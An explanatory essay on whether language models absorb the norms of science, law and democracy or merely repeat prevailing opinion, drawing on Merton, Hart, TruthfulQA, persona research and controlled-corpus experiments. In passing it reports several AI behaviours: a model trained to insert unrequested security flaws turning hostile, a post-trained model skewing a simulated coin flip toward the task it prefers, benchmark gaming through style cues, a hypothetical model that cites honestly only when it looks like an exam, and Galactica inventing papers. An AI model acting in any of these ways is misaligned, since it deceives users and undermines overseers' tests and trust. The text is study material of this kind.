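# Whether language models absorb the norms of science, law and democracy from their training text

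## What it means to absorb a norm rather than an opinion

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers train a model on an enormous amount of human writing, including scientific papers, court judgments, parliamentary debates, newspapers, government websites and anonymous posts. This writing is full of opinions, for example that a certain drug works or that a certain tax is unfair. It also reflects the rules people use to settle such questions. Scientists ask each other for data, judges give reasons, and governments that lose elections leave office.

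A model could absorb the opinions in its training text, the rules behind them, or some mixture. An *epistemic norm* is a rule about how to form, test, state or withdraw a claim. For example, "withdraw a finding when its data turn out to be false" is a norm, while "vaccines do not cause autism" is a claim. A society's *knowledge culture* is the set of institutions, habits and rules by which it decides what counts as known. It is an open question whether models absorb parts of that culture or mainly repeat the most common opinions in their training text. The question matters in practice because a model that only repeats common opinion will be wrong wherever that opinion is wrong.

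### How developers make a language model

A language model learns from a body of text called its *corpus*. Developers choose which text to collect, which to filter out, and which to repeat or weight more heavily. This is called *data selection*. The first and largest stage of training is *pretraining*, in which the model receives stretches of the corpus and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the token that actually followed slightly more probable. After trillions of tokens, the result is a *base model*, which continues whatever text a user supplies. Given a question, it may answer it or add five more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

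*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how writing about AI shapes the models that learn from it, used a published recipe for this. The model first learned to imitate 2.1 million sample answers (supervised fine-tuning). About 302,000 of these came from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, and at least 270,000 were mathematics exercises. The model was then trained on 150,000 pairs of answers, one acceptable and one to avoid, to prefer the acceptable kind (direct preference optimization). The full recipe ends with reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards correct ones, but the experimenters left that step out. Developers increasingly look to post-training for improvements, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article about the international report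 of that name.

The order of post-training steps differs between developers. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares base models with their post-trained versions, lists the steps for several open models. OLMo 2 was trained by imitation, then on preference pairs, then by reinforcement learning. Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before preference pairs, and finished with a further alignment stage. OLMo 3's developers trained three separate lines of models from its base model, one of which skipped imitation. Because these developers released intermediate versions, a researcher can put the same question to the model after each stage and see where the answer changes. This is the clearest available way to distinguish what a model learned from its corpus and what its developers added.

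Even a base model's training data may include more than ordinary human writing. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes midtraining, a stage after pretraining that is still part of building the base model. The developers drew 100 billion tokens from a pool of about two trillion and chose the mix largely by testing its effect on the model's capabilities. About 1.1 billion of those tokens were synthetic instruction data, reused from a set made for fine-tuning an earlier assistant. The base model was therefore trained on many model-written answers before post-training began. If it follows some rule of evidence, the rule may have come from ordinary human writing, from the selection of that writing, or from examples that developers added during midtraining.

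### The norms of science, law and democracy

The best-known list of scientific norms comes from the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, who named four in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942). Universalism requires scientists to judge a claim by impersonal criteria, fixed in advance, whatever the nationality, religion or rank of the person making it. Merton remarked that no Nuremberg decree could invalidate the Haber process. "Communism", which later writers call communalism, makes findings common property, so secrecy violates it. Disinterestedness keeps private advantage out of research. Merton attributed it to scrutiny by fellow experts, since he found no good evidence that scientists are more honest than other people. Organized skepticism means suspending judgement and examining every belief by evidence and logic, including beliefs that other institutions hold sacred.

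Nobody had written these norms down as a code, but Merton thought an observer could infer them from scientists' customs, from their many writings on the scientific spirit, and from their indignation when somebody breaks the rules. The writings and much of the indignation are text, so language models can be trained on them. An observer can even infer a norm from breaches of it. In 1914 scholars on both sides of the war dismissed the enemy's science as fraudulent or second-rate, and Merton pointed out that a charge of nationalist bias only makes sense to people who already think science should be free of it.

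Merton's critics reply that he described an ideal. Schug, Bilandzic and Kinnebrock (2025) review the dispute in *Endorsement of scientific norms among non-scientists*. From the 1970s on, sociologists pointed to "counter-norms" such as secrecy and self-interest, and a later survey found that climate scientists treated Merton's norms as guiding principles but only partly met them in daily practice. A model that learned from what scientists do, rather than from what they praise, might well learn the counter-norms too.

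Two more scientific norms matter here. The first is to report how uncertain a result is, which is subtler than "assert only what you believe". Between 1907 and 1912 the physicist William Henry Bragg argued in print that X-rays consist of material particles, although most of the evidence was against him. He admitted in a private letter that he claimed only that his theory was the best model so far, and an experiment with crystals then refuted it. Yet it is hard to say that he broke any rule of science by publishing. The second norm is correction, which journalism shares. Rauch (2021), in *A Terrible Statement Unless He Gets Away with It*, traces it to the first newspaper in North America, which in 1690 promised on its front page to correct any material mistake.

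Courts have their own norms. Judges must give reasons and base them on sources that others can look up, such as statutes or earlier judgments. Under precedent, courts must treat like cases alike, and in common-law countries lower courts must follow the rulings of higher ones. If the evidence doesn't settle a case, the side with the burden of proof loses, which in a criminal trial is the prosecution. Courts must also hear both sides before deciding.

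In a democracy, equal standing means that every citizen has the same vote and the same right to speak. Tolerating opposition means that the government may not treat criticism as a crime, and accepting a lost election means letting the winner govern. These norms concern power as much as knowledge, but Merton saw a connection between democracy and science. He counted universalism, one of his norms of science, among the guiding principles of democracy, however badly democracies live up to it.

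The American journalist Jonathan Rauch has made the fullest case that all these rules belong together. Rauch (2018), in *The Constitution of Knowledge*, argues that people in a free society need to agree on how to find out what is true, but not on what is true. Anyone may propose a hypothesis. It becomes knowledge once it has persuaded people under sustained criticism, and it stays knowledge only until somebody debunks it. He counts science, the courts and journalism among the institutions that work this way. The government doesn't send Elvis Presley a Social Security check, however many people believe he is alive. In his later book, Rauch reduces the system to two rules, that nobody has the final say and that nobody has personal authority. The Washington Examiner's *How to seek truth*, a review of that book, illustrates the second rule with Linus Pauling, whose claims about vitamin C still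 had to be checked even though he had won a Nobel Prize in chemistry.

Rauch extends the idea to politics by comparing it with the United States Constitution. Both systems rule out coercion, spread decisions over many people and make those people answer to one another. He calls this an extended analogy, concedes that he may have overworked it, and includes only "aspects of jurisprudence". His caution is justified. A scientific question can always reopen, whereas a supreme court's ruling ends the case, and precedent gives that court the kind of authority Rauch denies to persons. An election decides who governs by counting votes, and the Elvis example rules out deciding facts that way. The three fields share something narrower than Rauch's two rules: the parties accept a public procedure before they know whom it will favour, and it binds the winner as well as the loser. A model that had absorbed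 this would also have to apply the right procedure to each question.

### Habits, rules and three levels of absorption

People can behave alike without following any rule. In "Sovereign and Subject", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart compared a group that goes to the cinema on Saturday nights with a group whose men bare their heads in church. Nobody need object if someone skips the cinema, but a man who keeps his hat on in church is criticised, and most of the group, often including the man himself, think the criticism is justified. Hart said that the churchgoers' rule has an "internal aspect", meaning that at least some of them see the behaviour as a standard for everyone. Similarly, chess players all move the queen in the same way and also have views about how anyone ought to move it.

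Hart used the distinction to explain how authority passes from one ruler to the next. Suppose a people has long obeyed a king called Rex. When Rex dies, their habit of obeying him gives his son no right to rule, because they have not yet formed a habit of obeying the son. The son has that right only if people already accept a rule that gives the throne to whoever meets a certain description. Elections work in much the same way. A loser who accepts the result defers to a rule about the office and need not like the winner.

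Three levels of absorption follow from Hart's distinction, although he did not define them himself. A model *states* a norm when it describes the norm correctly. It *follows* the norm when it acts on it without being reminded. It *holds to* the norm when it keeps acting on it despite contrary pressure from a user, a goal or common opinion.

Someone can state a norm without accepting it. In *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, a study of Hart's idea, Shapiro (2006) gives the example of an observer who reports that Episcopalians require men to take off their hats in church. The observer need not accept the rule. Shapiro also lists signs of acceptance: people follow the rule, criticize others who don't, don't object when others make such criticisms, and use words like "ought" and "wrong". "I ought not to have done that" is decent evidence of acceptance when a person says it, but much weaker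 evidence when a language model produces it, because the training text contains many such sentences and pretraining rewards the model for reproducing them.

Following a norm is better evidence of having absorbed it, but Shapiro's essay also helps show why this evidence is incomplete. The "bad man" described by the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes obeys the law solely to escape punishment, so he acts differently from a law-abiding neighbour only when he can break the law safely. Similarly, a model might cite real sources whenever a prompt looks like an exam and invent them when it doesn't. Observing it only under exam conditions would never reveal this.

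An experimenter can test whether a model has absorbed a norm without deciding whether it accepts anything or has an inner life. Hart insisted that feelings of being bound are neither necessary nor sufficient for a rule, and Shapiro describes acceptance as a standing disposition that people may have for any reason, including a judge's pay. Dispositions can show in behavior. The experimenter can change the nationality of the scientist behind a claim and see whether the model asks for the same evidence. She can also check whether it objects when someone else breaks the rule, whether it admits its own breach when a user points one out, and whether it still does these things when the prompt is reworded.

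Such tests establish a pattern of conduct, but not whether anything like Hart's critical attitude is behind it. Some legal philosophers doubt that a social practice is enough to create a rule, even among humans. For example, people generally stand back from the curb before crossing a busy road, though no rule requires it.

### Three meanings of "prevailing opinion"

The rival hypothesis, that models repeat prevailing opinion, is vague until we specify whose opinion. Prevailing opinion may mean what most people think, what most documents express, or what most specialists in a field believe (*expert consensus*).

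Counts of opinion by person and by document can differ because some people write far more than others. In an invented population of 1,000, 700 people hold view A and write one page each, while 300 hold view B and write five pages each. A survey would find 70 per cent support for A, but 1,500 of the 2,200 pages, or 68 per cent, would favour B. If developers then filtered the pages for quality, keeping half of those for A and a tenth of those for B, the corpus would hold 350 pages for A and 150 for B, putting A back at 70 per cent. A model that echoes "prevailing opinion" would favour A or B depending on which of these counts it tracked.

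Parts of the public reject findings that the relevant scientists no longer debate, such as the effect of greenhouse gases on the climate. *Worldview-motivated rejection of science and the norms of science* (Lewandowsky and Oberauer, 2021) reports two representative surveys of more than 1,000 people each, in which attitudes to Merton's norms predicted whether people accepted vaccination and climate science. Merton had suggested that the public and scientists differ partly because laypeople mostly cannot check a scientific theory and often find a myth more plausible, since it is closer to common sense.

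### Why most questions cannot decide the matter

A model asked whether smoking causes lung cancer will correctly answer yes. The evidence supports this answer, but most people and nearly all specialists also believe it, and most documents express it. A researcher therefore can't tell from the answer how the model arrived at it.

A model's answer is evidence that it has absorbed a norm, rather than an opinion, only to the extent that a norm-absorbing model would be more likely to give that answer than an opinion-repeating one. If both kinds of model would answer yes with probability 0.95, a yes doesn't help distinguish them, even when repeated over a thousand such questions. If a norm-absorbing model would give a certain answer with probability 0.8 and an opinion-repeating model with probability 0.2, that answer multiplies the odds that the model has absorbed the norm by four.

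Asking a model whether it supports these norms is a weak test of whether it has absorbed them, because the norms are popular. In a German survey of 1,007 people, Schug and colleagues measured support for communalism, disinterestedness, organized skepticism and originality, a later addition to Merton's list. Average support was 5.33 on a scale from 1 to 7. A model that merely repeated the German public's opinions would therefore endorse open data and systematic doubt. Norms are hard to measure even in humans, since answers to the survey's four questions about universalism were so inconsistent that the researchers dropped that norm from the analysis.

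### A widely cited paper that its journal retracts

A case in which the norm and common opinion lead to different answers would help distinguish the two. One example is a retraction, a journal's public withdrawal of a paper that it no longer considers reliable. Suppose a clinical trial reports that a drug prevents strokes, and two thousand articles and news stories repeat the result. The journal then finds that the data were fabricated and retracts the paper, but only forty documents mention the retraction. In the training text, documents that repeat the result still outnumber those that mention the retraction by fifty to one.

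Under the norm of correction, those numbers don't matter, because all two thousand documents rely on one set of data, and the data are gone. The drug may still work, but this trial no longer gives any reason to think so. The two hypotheses therefore predict different behavior.

| What the experimenter does | A model that repeats the commonest view in its documents | A model that has absorbed the norm of correction |
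|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the drug prevents strokes | Answers yes and cites the trial | Leaves the trial out, provided it has learned of the retraction |
| Supplies the retraction notice and asks for a review of the evidence | Goes on relying on the trial | Drops the trial and looks for independent evidence |
| Trains the model on more articles that merely repeat the trial | Becomes more confident | Stays where it was |
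| Adds that everyone in the field still cites the paper | Puts the trial back in | Keeps it out and explains why |

A model that can explain, when asked, why it should not rely on retracted papers has only stated the norm. It follows the norm if it leaves out a retracted trial without being prompted, and holds to the norm if it still leaves the trial out when the user wants it included.

To test whether a model stops relying on a trial once a journal has found it fabricated, the experimenter has to put the journal's notice in the prompt. Otherwise the model may rely on the trial only because it has never seen the notice, which doesn't show that it lacks the norm. But models also tend to go along with whatever is in the prompt, so a model that drops the trial might only be complying. A useful control is to replace the notice with an anonymous post claiming that the trial is wrong. A model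 with the norm should treat the journal's finding as decisive and the post as a reason to look further, whereas a merely compliant model will drop the trial in both cases.

Researchers have begun to test how models treat retracted papers, but famous retractions make poor test material. A model could reject Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking a vaccine to autism by repeating what newspapers have written about it for years. Obscure papers are better, but specialists may have stopped relying on those too, and then a model that repeats expert consensus looks the same as one that applies the norm against relying on retracted work. An invented paper with an invented retraction avoids this problem, because no one has an opinion of it yet for the model to repeat. Researchers should test the base model as well as the assistant, because a developer may have put a rule about retractions into the post-training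 examples.

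## What learning to predict text should be expected to teach

The goal of pretraining can be written down exactly. At each position in the corpus, the model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and training makes the average penalty as small as possible:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens in the corpus, xₜ is the token at position t, and the tokens before it are its context. The penalty is 0.69 if the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 if it gave it 0.01. The formula doesn't refer to truth, so predicting a true sentence lowers the penalty only where that sentence appears in the corpus.

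### A misconception with a 60 per cent majority

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 documents about whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, of which 600 repeat the misconception that it does and 400 correct it. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can treat the claim as a single choice between two continuations.

| Probability the model gives to the misconception | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1.85 |
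| 60% | 0.67 |
| 1% | 2.77 |

Of these three models, the one that almost always gives the true answer does worst. The one that almost always gives the majority's answer also does badly, because confident mistakes are penalized heavily. The model that matches the proportions in the corpus gets the lowest possible penalty.

A good predictor also uses the context. Suppose 100 of the documents are encyclopedia pages, and 95 of those correct the misconception. Of the other 900 documents, 595 repeat it, or 66 per cent. When the context doesn't indicate the kind of document, the ideal predictor gives the misconception a probability of 60 per cent. After a passage that could only come from an encyclopedia, it gives 5 per cent. Using this information lowers the average penalty from 0.67 to 0.60, so pretraining pushes a model to tell kinds of document apart.

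Even a weak clue can change the model's answer. Suppose 80 of the 100 encyclopedia pages open in a formal style, and so do 90 of the other documents, at the same rate whichever side they take. About 63 of these 170 formal documents repeat the misconception, so a formal opening lowers the misconception's probability to 37 per cent. If the model always outputs its most probable answer, as many tests require, adding the formal opening changes its answer from always wrong to always correct.

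An ideal predictor therefore repeats the opinion that prevails in the kind of document its prompt resembles, which refines the hypothesis that models repeat prevailing opinion. This can look like good judgement when the prompt resembles an encyclopedia, but the predictor has not checked whether the opinion is true. If 95 of the encyclopedia pages had repeated the misconception, it would have followed them just as closely.

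### Imitative falsehoods and what became of TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it is likely according to the training text. The paper contrasts these with mistakes of ordinary incompetence, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 answering 14,812 when asked for 1241 × 123 (the correct answer is 152,643). A better predictor should make fewer mistakes of incompetence but produce more imitative falsehoods, because it reproduces popular errors more faithfully.

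"TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" tested language models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, including one about knuckle-cracking. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58 per cent of them truthfully, against 94 per cent for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. But larger models did better when the experimenters changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia. This suggests that popular errors, rather than the form of the questions, caused the wrong answers.

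The experimenters chose 437 of the questions by testing candidates on GPT-3 and dropping those it consistently got right, so the 58 per cent is not a general error rate. They also counted "no comment" as truthful, and only 21 per cent of the best model's answers were both true and informative. Changing the prompt affected how often GPT-3 was truthful but had no significant effect on how often it was both truthful and informative, so telling it to be careful mostly made its answers more evasive.

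*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), by the benchmark's creators, reports that larger base models no longer seemed to do worse, though it leaves open whether this held when models wrote their own answers. It describes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model tested, as probably close to human performance. Assistants scored well above base models of similar general ability, which the paper presents as a sign that post-training makes models more truthful. The prediction that better imitation would bring more popular falsehoods has therefore failed as a general rule. The knuckle-cracking example suggests one possible reason. A better predictor may also be better at recognising when a question calls for the encyclopedia's answer, though nobody has shown that this is what happened.

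The benchmark also partly tests style. Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6 per cent accuracy on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Lin and colleagues responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer, but style still helps identify the true one. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a classifier that uses only six surface features, such as length, hedging and whether the answer opens with a negation. It picks the true answer 68.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In the benchmark, 25 per cent of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6 per cent of the false ones.

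A model could therefore score highly by imitating the style of careful answers. Even without that shortcut, it could do well by imitating encyclopedias. A commenter on *Gaming TruthfulQA* said that Wikipedia made up 60 per cent of the sources for the correct answers.

### Whether models capture only the form of words

Emily Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West make a more basic objection to the idea that models absorb norms. Their essay is one of four published with replies in *How should the advent of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023). They argue that language models are "simply models of word form distributions", and that these distributions differ from the information a reader takes from a text. Their most relevant example is citation. A scientist reads a paper and then reports what it found, whereas a model asked for a literature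 review first produces a claim and then predicts which citation might go with it. The result looks like scholarship but breaks the rule that makes citations useful, which is that a claim should come from the source it cites.

Galactica, a model that Meta trained on scientific text and released in 2022, seems to support the view that models can learn the form of scientific writing without its norms. Meta took it offline after three days because it invented papers, sometimes under the names of real scientists. It had clearly learned what references look like, but it is less clear whether this shows that text can't teach the norm of citing real work, because a list of references contains hardly any trace of the reading behind it. A model might learn more from text in which somebody complains about a false citation.

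Eric Schulz and colleagues reply in the same article that Bender's group oversimplifies. They say that models trained with human feedback and instructions can also synthesize concepts and criticise their own output, but concede that a model without these steps is "rather uninspiring". They therefore credit post-training with much of what impresses them, which gives little support to the idea that a model absorbs norms from the corpus alone.

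Bender's group answers that people can take responsibility for their mistakes and learn from them, whereas tools merely produce errors. This objection is about accountability, so it would apply even to a model that cited flawlessly. Someone who promises to correct an error risks their reputation, and no pattern in a model's text creates that risk. Tests of a model's conduct don't address accountability in this sense.

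### Does predicting a judge require knowing the law?

The argument for absorption starts from the objective of predicting text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that a model can't reliably continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 unless it has learned how to multiply, and that predicting varied chess games requires knowing the rules of chess. There are far too many possible multiplication problems and chess games to memorise.

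The argument also applies to science and law. A judgment might say that the claimant had six years to sue and then give dates seven years apart. If claimants win 55 per cent of all such cases but nearly always lose when they sue late, a model that compares the dates will predict the outcome much better than one that uses only the average. A methods section that mentions two groups of patients will probably then explain how the researchers assigned them. A model can better predict a parliamentary debate if it has learned who may speak next and which remarks the speaker of the house will rule out of order.

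Pretraining rewards a model for representing rules, but a model can represent a rule without obeying it. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job. The model has to represent David's ambition in order to write that he gives her a lukewarm reference. Similarly, a corpus that contains both honest and fabricated papers rewards a model for predicting both, so a model would predict the corpus better if it had learned how fraudsters choose plausible numbers.

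Chess makes the argument look stronger than it is. Recorded games contain almost no illegal moves, so the likely move is nearly always legal. People break many epistemic norms more often than that. If scientists believe that they should publish failed experiments but mostly publish successful ones, a paper will most likely report a positive result. A predictor would learn the norm from editorials that call for publishing failed experiments, and the opposite habit from the papers. It could then state the norm correctly and still break it when asked to write up an experiment.

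The prediction objective by itself should produce a base model that states norms well and follows them when the surrounding text does. It gives no reason to expect that the model will keep following them when the surrounding text points the other way. An ideal predictor changes its conduct whenever the context suggests a different author, so after several pages of careful or sloppy reasoning it would continue in the same manner. One could argue that imitating a rule-follower well enough is the same as following the rule. Hart and Shapiro's accounts lend this some support, since they identify acceptance of a rule with a standing disposition rather than a feeling. But by that standard the imitation must also be a standing disposition, which means it has to persist when the context changes.

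### A model as a cast of authors

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a *persona* as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. A person can have one persona even if they write formally at work and casually to friends. Because these traits are consistent, working out who is speaking makes the next words easier to predict. If models learn to recognise kinds of author, post-training might work by selecting one of them.

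Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, used this idea to explain how a model might learn to tell truth from falsehood from unlabelled training text. Truthful sources such as the BBC and the New York Times resemble one another in style and agree on many facts. A model could group them together and expect a member of the group to be right about a new topic too. The researchers defined "truthful" as consistent with what most experts in a field believe, so their account concerns expert consensus.

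Researchers trained Alpaca, an early assistant, on true answers to 80 per cent of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. The share of truthful answers rose from 39 to 74 per cent according to an automatic judge, and from 32 to 58 per cent according to human judges. Training on false answers lowered the share to 10 per cent according to the automatic judge. Training on ordinary trivia didn't help, so practice at answering questions can't explain the gain.

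Style might explain some of this effect. Joshi and colleagues noted that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, and later audits confirmed that true answers in the benchmark differ in style from false ones. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, training on true answers raised truthfulness only from 54 to 59 per cent, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31 per cent. This is decent evidence that untruthfulness spreads across topics, but the evidence that truthfulness does is much weaker.

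Their second experiment shows more clearly that the persona account needs some authors to be consistently truthful. They trained a tiny model on equations attributed to invented authors. Each symbol had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the experimenters picked one at random to count as true. In one version, some authors were reliably right about every symbol and others reliably wrong. When the model then met a mostly truthful author using a symbol that this author had never used in training, it predicted the true result. In the other version, each author was right about different symbols, and the model predicted the false result for that same author. The model had seen the true meaning of every symbol in both versions, but in the second no group of authors was reliably right about all of them.

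Because the experimenters chose the "true" meanings at random, the model could not have discovered them by checking whether they were true. It learned which authors to group together. The same process would work for a group of conspiracy theorists who share the same beliefs. Experiments that train models on deliberately contradictory text test whether truth has any further advantage.

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, apply the persona idea to assistants in general. On their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Their most striking evidence is that a model trained to insert security flaws into code when users haven't asked for them also begins to express hostility to humans on unrelated topics. This doesn't happen when the users in the training examples ask for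 insecure code, even though the code is the same. This makes sense if training shifts the model towards the sort of character who would give such answers, because only the unrequested flaws suggest malice.

There is also evidence that the characters exist before post-training. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as evil. Strengthening it makes the model's output more typical of that trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors appear early in the pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model and then remain stable.

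The account implies that a model learns a range of epistemic norms from the corpus and the developer chooses among them. It also suggests that the model learns some norms together. Training it to cite carefully could also make it more careful about uncertainty, because the same people tend to do both. It may also pick up traits nobody wanted, such as the secrecy and self-interest that Merton's critics found among real scientists. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* suggests that the assistant may be a patchwork of many speakers and may value things its developers never intended.

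It is uncertain how much of an assistant's behavior this explains. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to decide between a task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. The model completed the message with the result leading to the preferred task 88 per cent of the time, while its base model produced the two results about equally often across versions of the experiment. Post-training had evidently changed how the model writes the user's text as well as the Assistant's. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that post-trained models match human behavior less well than their base models do, and that the gap is growing in newer models. This makes it harder to assume that the finished assistant resembles any author in the corpus, but it doesn't refute the persona account, since an unusually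 knowledgeable and patient character would also differ from most people. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter version of the argument, acknowledges that longer post-training could make future models less persona-like.

### Norms that no single author follows alone

A model that can imitate many authors still isn't a scientific community. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models with markets, bureaucracies and elections. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, although the market understands nothing. Large models condense human writing in a similar way, and users can rearrange the result, for instance by asking for an argument in plainer words. Farrell and colleagues therefore say that these systems "have no conception of truth and falsity".

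That claim is stronger than their comparison supports. A summary can preserve the difference between reliable and unreliable sources, as the encyclopedia example shows. Joshi and colleagues used Alpaca's internal activity while it read a question to predict, somewhat better than chance, whether its answer would be truthful. But this signal may reflect style or false assumptions in the question, so it doesn't show that Alpaca has a conception of truth either.

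Their argument about institutions is more useful here. To make printed books reliable, people had to add editors, peer review and libel law, and they had to fight for these and keep revising them. Merton similarly attributed disinterested conduct among scientists to scrutiny by their colleagues. A corpus may include a published correction, but it mostly leaves out the reader's complaint and the editor's fear for the publication's reputation. A model could therefore learn the wording of the correction without acquiring anything that would make it issue one.

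Institutions do shape the text. Encyclopedia pages in the example are right 95 per cent of the time because editors removed the errors, and a model that imitates the pages benefits from this work. But the model picks up only the results of that work, and only up to the date of its corpus. If a large trial found next year that knuckle-cracking does cause arthritis, the editors would rewrite their pages, but the model would keep giving the old answer until somebody retrained it or put the new evidence in its prompt.

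An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026 restates the view with a focus on bureaucracy. It describes models as "coarse-grainings", simplifications that keep the main patterns and discard detail. Training for good average performance means accepting worse performance on rare cases, which are often where institutions matter most. An official who meets a case that the rules did not foresee can use it to refine her understanding of the policy, while an algorithm applies the boundary it has already learned, possibly with too much confidence. The essay extends this contrast to language models by reasoning about statistical models in general, and doesn't test it. Unlike a fixed classifier, a language model can read and discuss the unusual facts, so experiments are needed to find out how badly it handles new cases.

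The essay also argues that institutions do things that a summary of their documents could not. During the Second World War, the American War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones. No formula could settle this, and in the essay's account, officials at every level of such an organisation keep adjusting their goals and methods to one another. Much of law and democracy works like this. An appeal requires a second court with power over the first, and conceding an election requires an opponent who takes office.

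A single model can therefore absorb only part of these norms. It can give reasons, present both sides and withdraw a claim, and experimenters can test whether it does, but it can't independently replicate its own findings or act as a court of appeal for its own decisions. Farrell and colleagues suggest that developers could build something closer to a society, in which models with different perspectives debate one another. The models would have to differ substantially, since copies of one model would tend to miss the same mistakes.

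## Experiments that train models on chosen text

An ideal predictor would reproduce the mix of true and false claims in its training text. Real models predict imperfectly, so they might still favour true claims, for instance because true claims fit together and are easier to learn. Experiments on ordinary training text can't show whether this happens, because true claims are often also the most frequent and the best written. Some researchers have therefore made their own corpora, in which they control how often each claim appears and who seems to be making it.

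### Correct and wrong solutions in equal numbers

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics. The main corpus contains 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. The two solutions look alike and occur equally often, so neither style nor frequency gives the correct one an advantage.

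In one version of the corpus, the errors are random. A step that should give 2x + 15 might give 2x + 11, and the next problem might contain an unrelated error. In the other version, the errors are coherent, meaning that a single false rule produces all the errors in problems of one type. For example, every wrong solution might expand a(b + c) as ab + c instead of ab + ac, so the wrong solutions are consistent with one another.

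After training, Krestnikov measured how much probability the model gave to the correct solution and to every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have written. The score is the correct solution's share of the total:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + ΣP(wrongᵢ))

A score of 50 per cent means the model only reproduces the proportions in its corpus, while a score reliably above 50 means it favours the correct answer for some reason other than frequency.

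| Parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) | Share, random errors | Pairwise test, random errors | Share, coherent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

With random errors, the 86-million-parameter model favoured the correct answers nine percentage points more often than their frequency in the corpus would justify. A second corpus, built with a different generator, gave almost the same result at that size (59.4 per cent). With coherent errors, no model in the table favoured the correct answer. The scores just below 50 per cent are weak evidence of a slight preference for the false rule, because the false solutions were about half a token shorter on average and shorter strings get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the scores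 were between 46.7 and 49.3 per cent.

The smallest models scored far below 50 on random errors partly because they are bad at arithmetic. A 3.5-million-parameter model that Krestnikov trained on a related corpus with no errors still gave about a third of the probability to wrong answers it had never seen. Scores below 50 are therefore weak evidence of anything, though a model is unlikely to score above 50 by accident.

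### Why the usual test exaggerates

Most earlier research on contradictory training text used a pairwise test, which measures how often a model gives the correct answer a higher probability than one particular wrong answer. This test becomes easier to pass as the number of possible errors grows. Suppose a model has learned that half the solutions to a problem are wrong, but can't predict which of twelve errors will appear. It gives the correct answer a probability of 50 per cent and each error about 4 per cent. The correct answer then wins every pairwise comparison, even though the model gives it no more probability than its frequency in the training text.

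The 86-million-parameter model passed the pairwise test 87.4 per cent of the time, 37 points above chance, while the share was nine points above chance. For the three smaller models, the pairwise test suggests a strong preference for truth, but the share shows none.

Krestnikov has withdrawn three claims from an earlier version of the paper, which relied on the pairwise test. The most important was that a model favours the truth more strongly when the false alternative takes more information to describe. The evidence came from corpora in which the program picked one of several false rules at random for each problem. Going from one false rule to two raised the pairwise score from 47 to 79 per cent, but the share went from 47.9 to 47.8. A second experiment, which made a single false rule progressively longer, failed in the same way. Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that coherent errors push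 a model below chance and that the preference for truth appears at every model size. The title still mentions compression, but Krestnikov now presents it as the motivation for the experiments, not as a mechanism they established.

The share did depend on whether the model could predict the error. In a further experiment with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct answer always had the same set of about 17 wrong alternatives, and only the method of choosing among them for the corpus varied. When the choice was random, the correct answer's share was about 55%. It fell to about 43% when the error followed a rule the model could learn, based on the last digit of one number in the problem. For example, problems with a 7 in that place might always come out 4 too high. When the choice depended on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was just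 under 50%.

The share may have fallen because the models became less sure of the correct answer, rather than because they came to prefer the false system. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still held 65 per cent of the probability in a direct comparison with the wrong answer that the digit selected. Krestnikov can't separate these explanations, having saved only the ratios and deleted the models. With one consistent false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in a problem and left the remaining steps correct, models still favoured the correct answer at every size from 3.5 to 86 million parameters, and nobody knows why.

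### From toy mathematics to public questions

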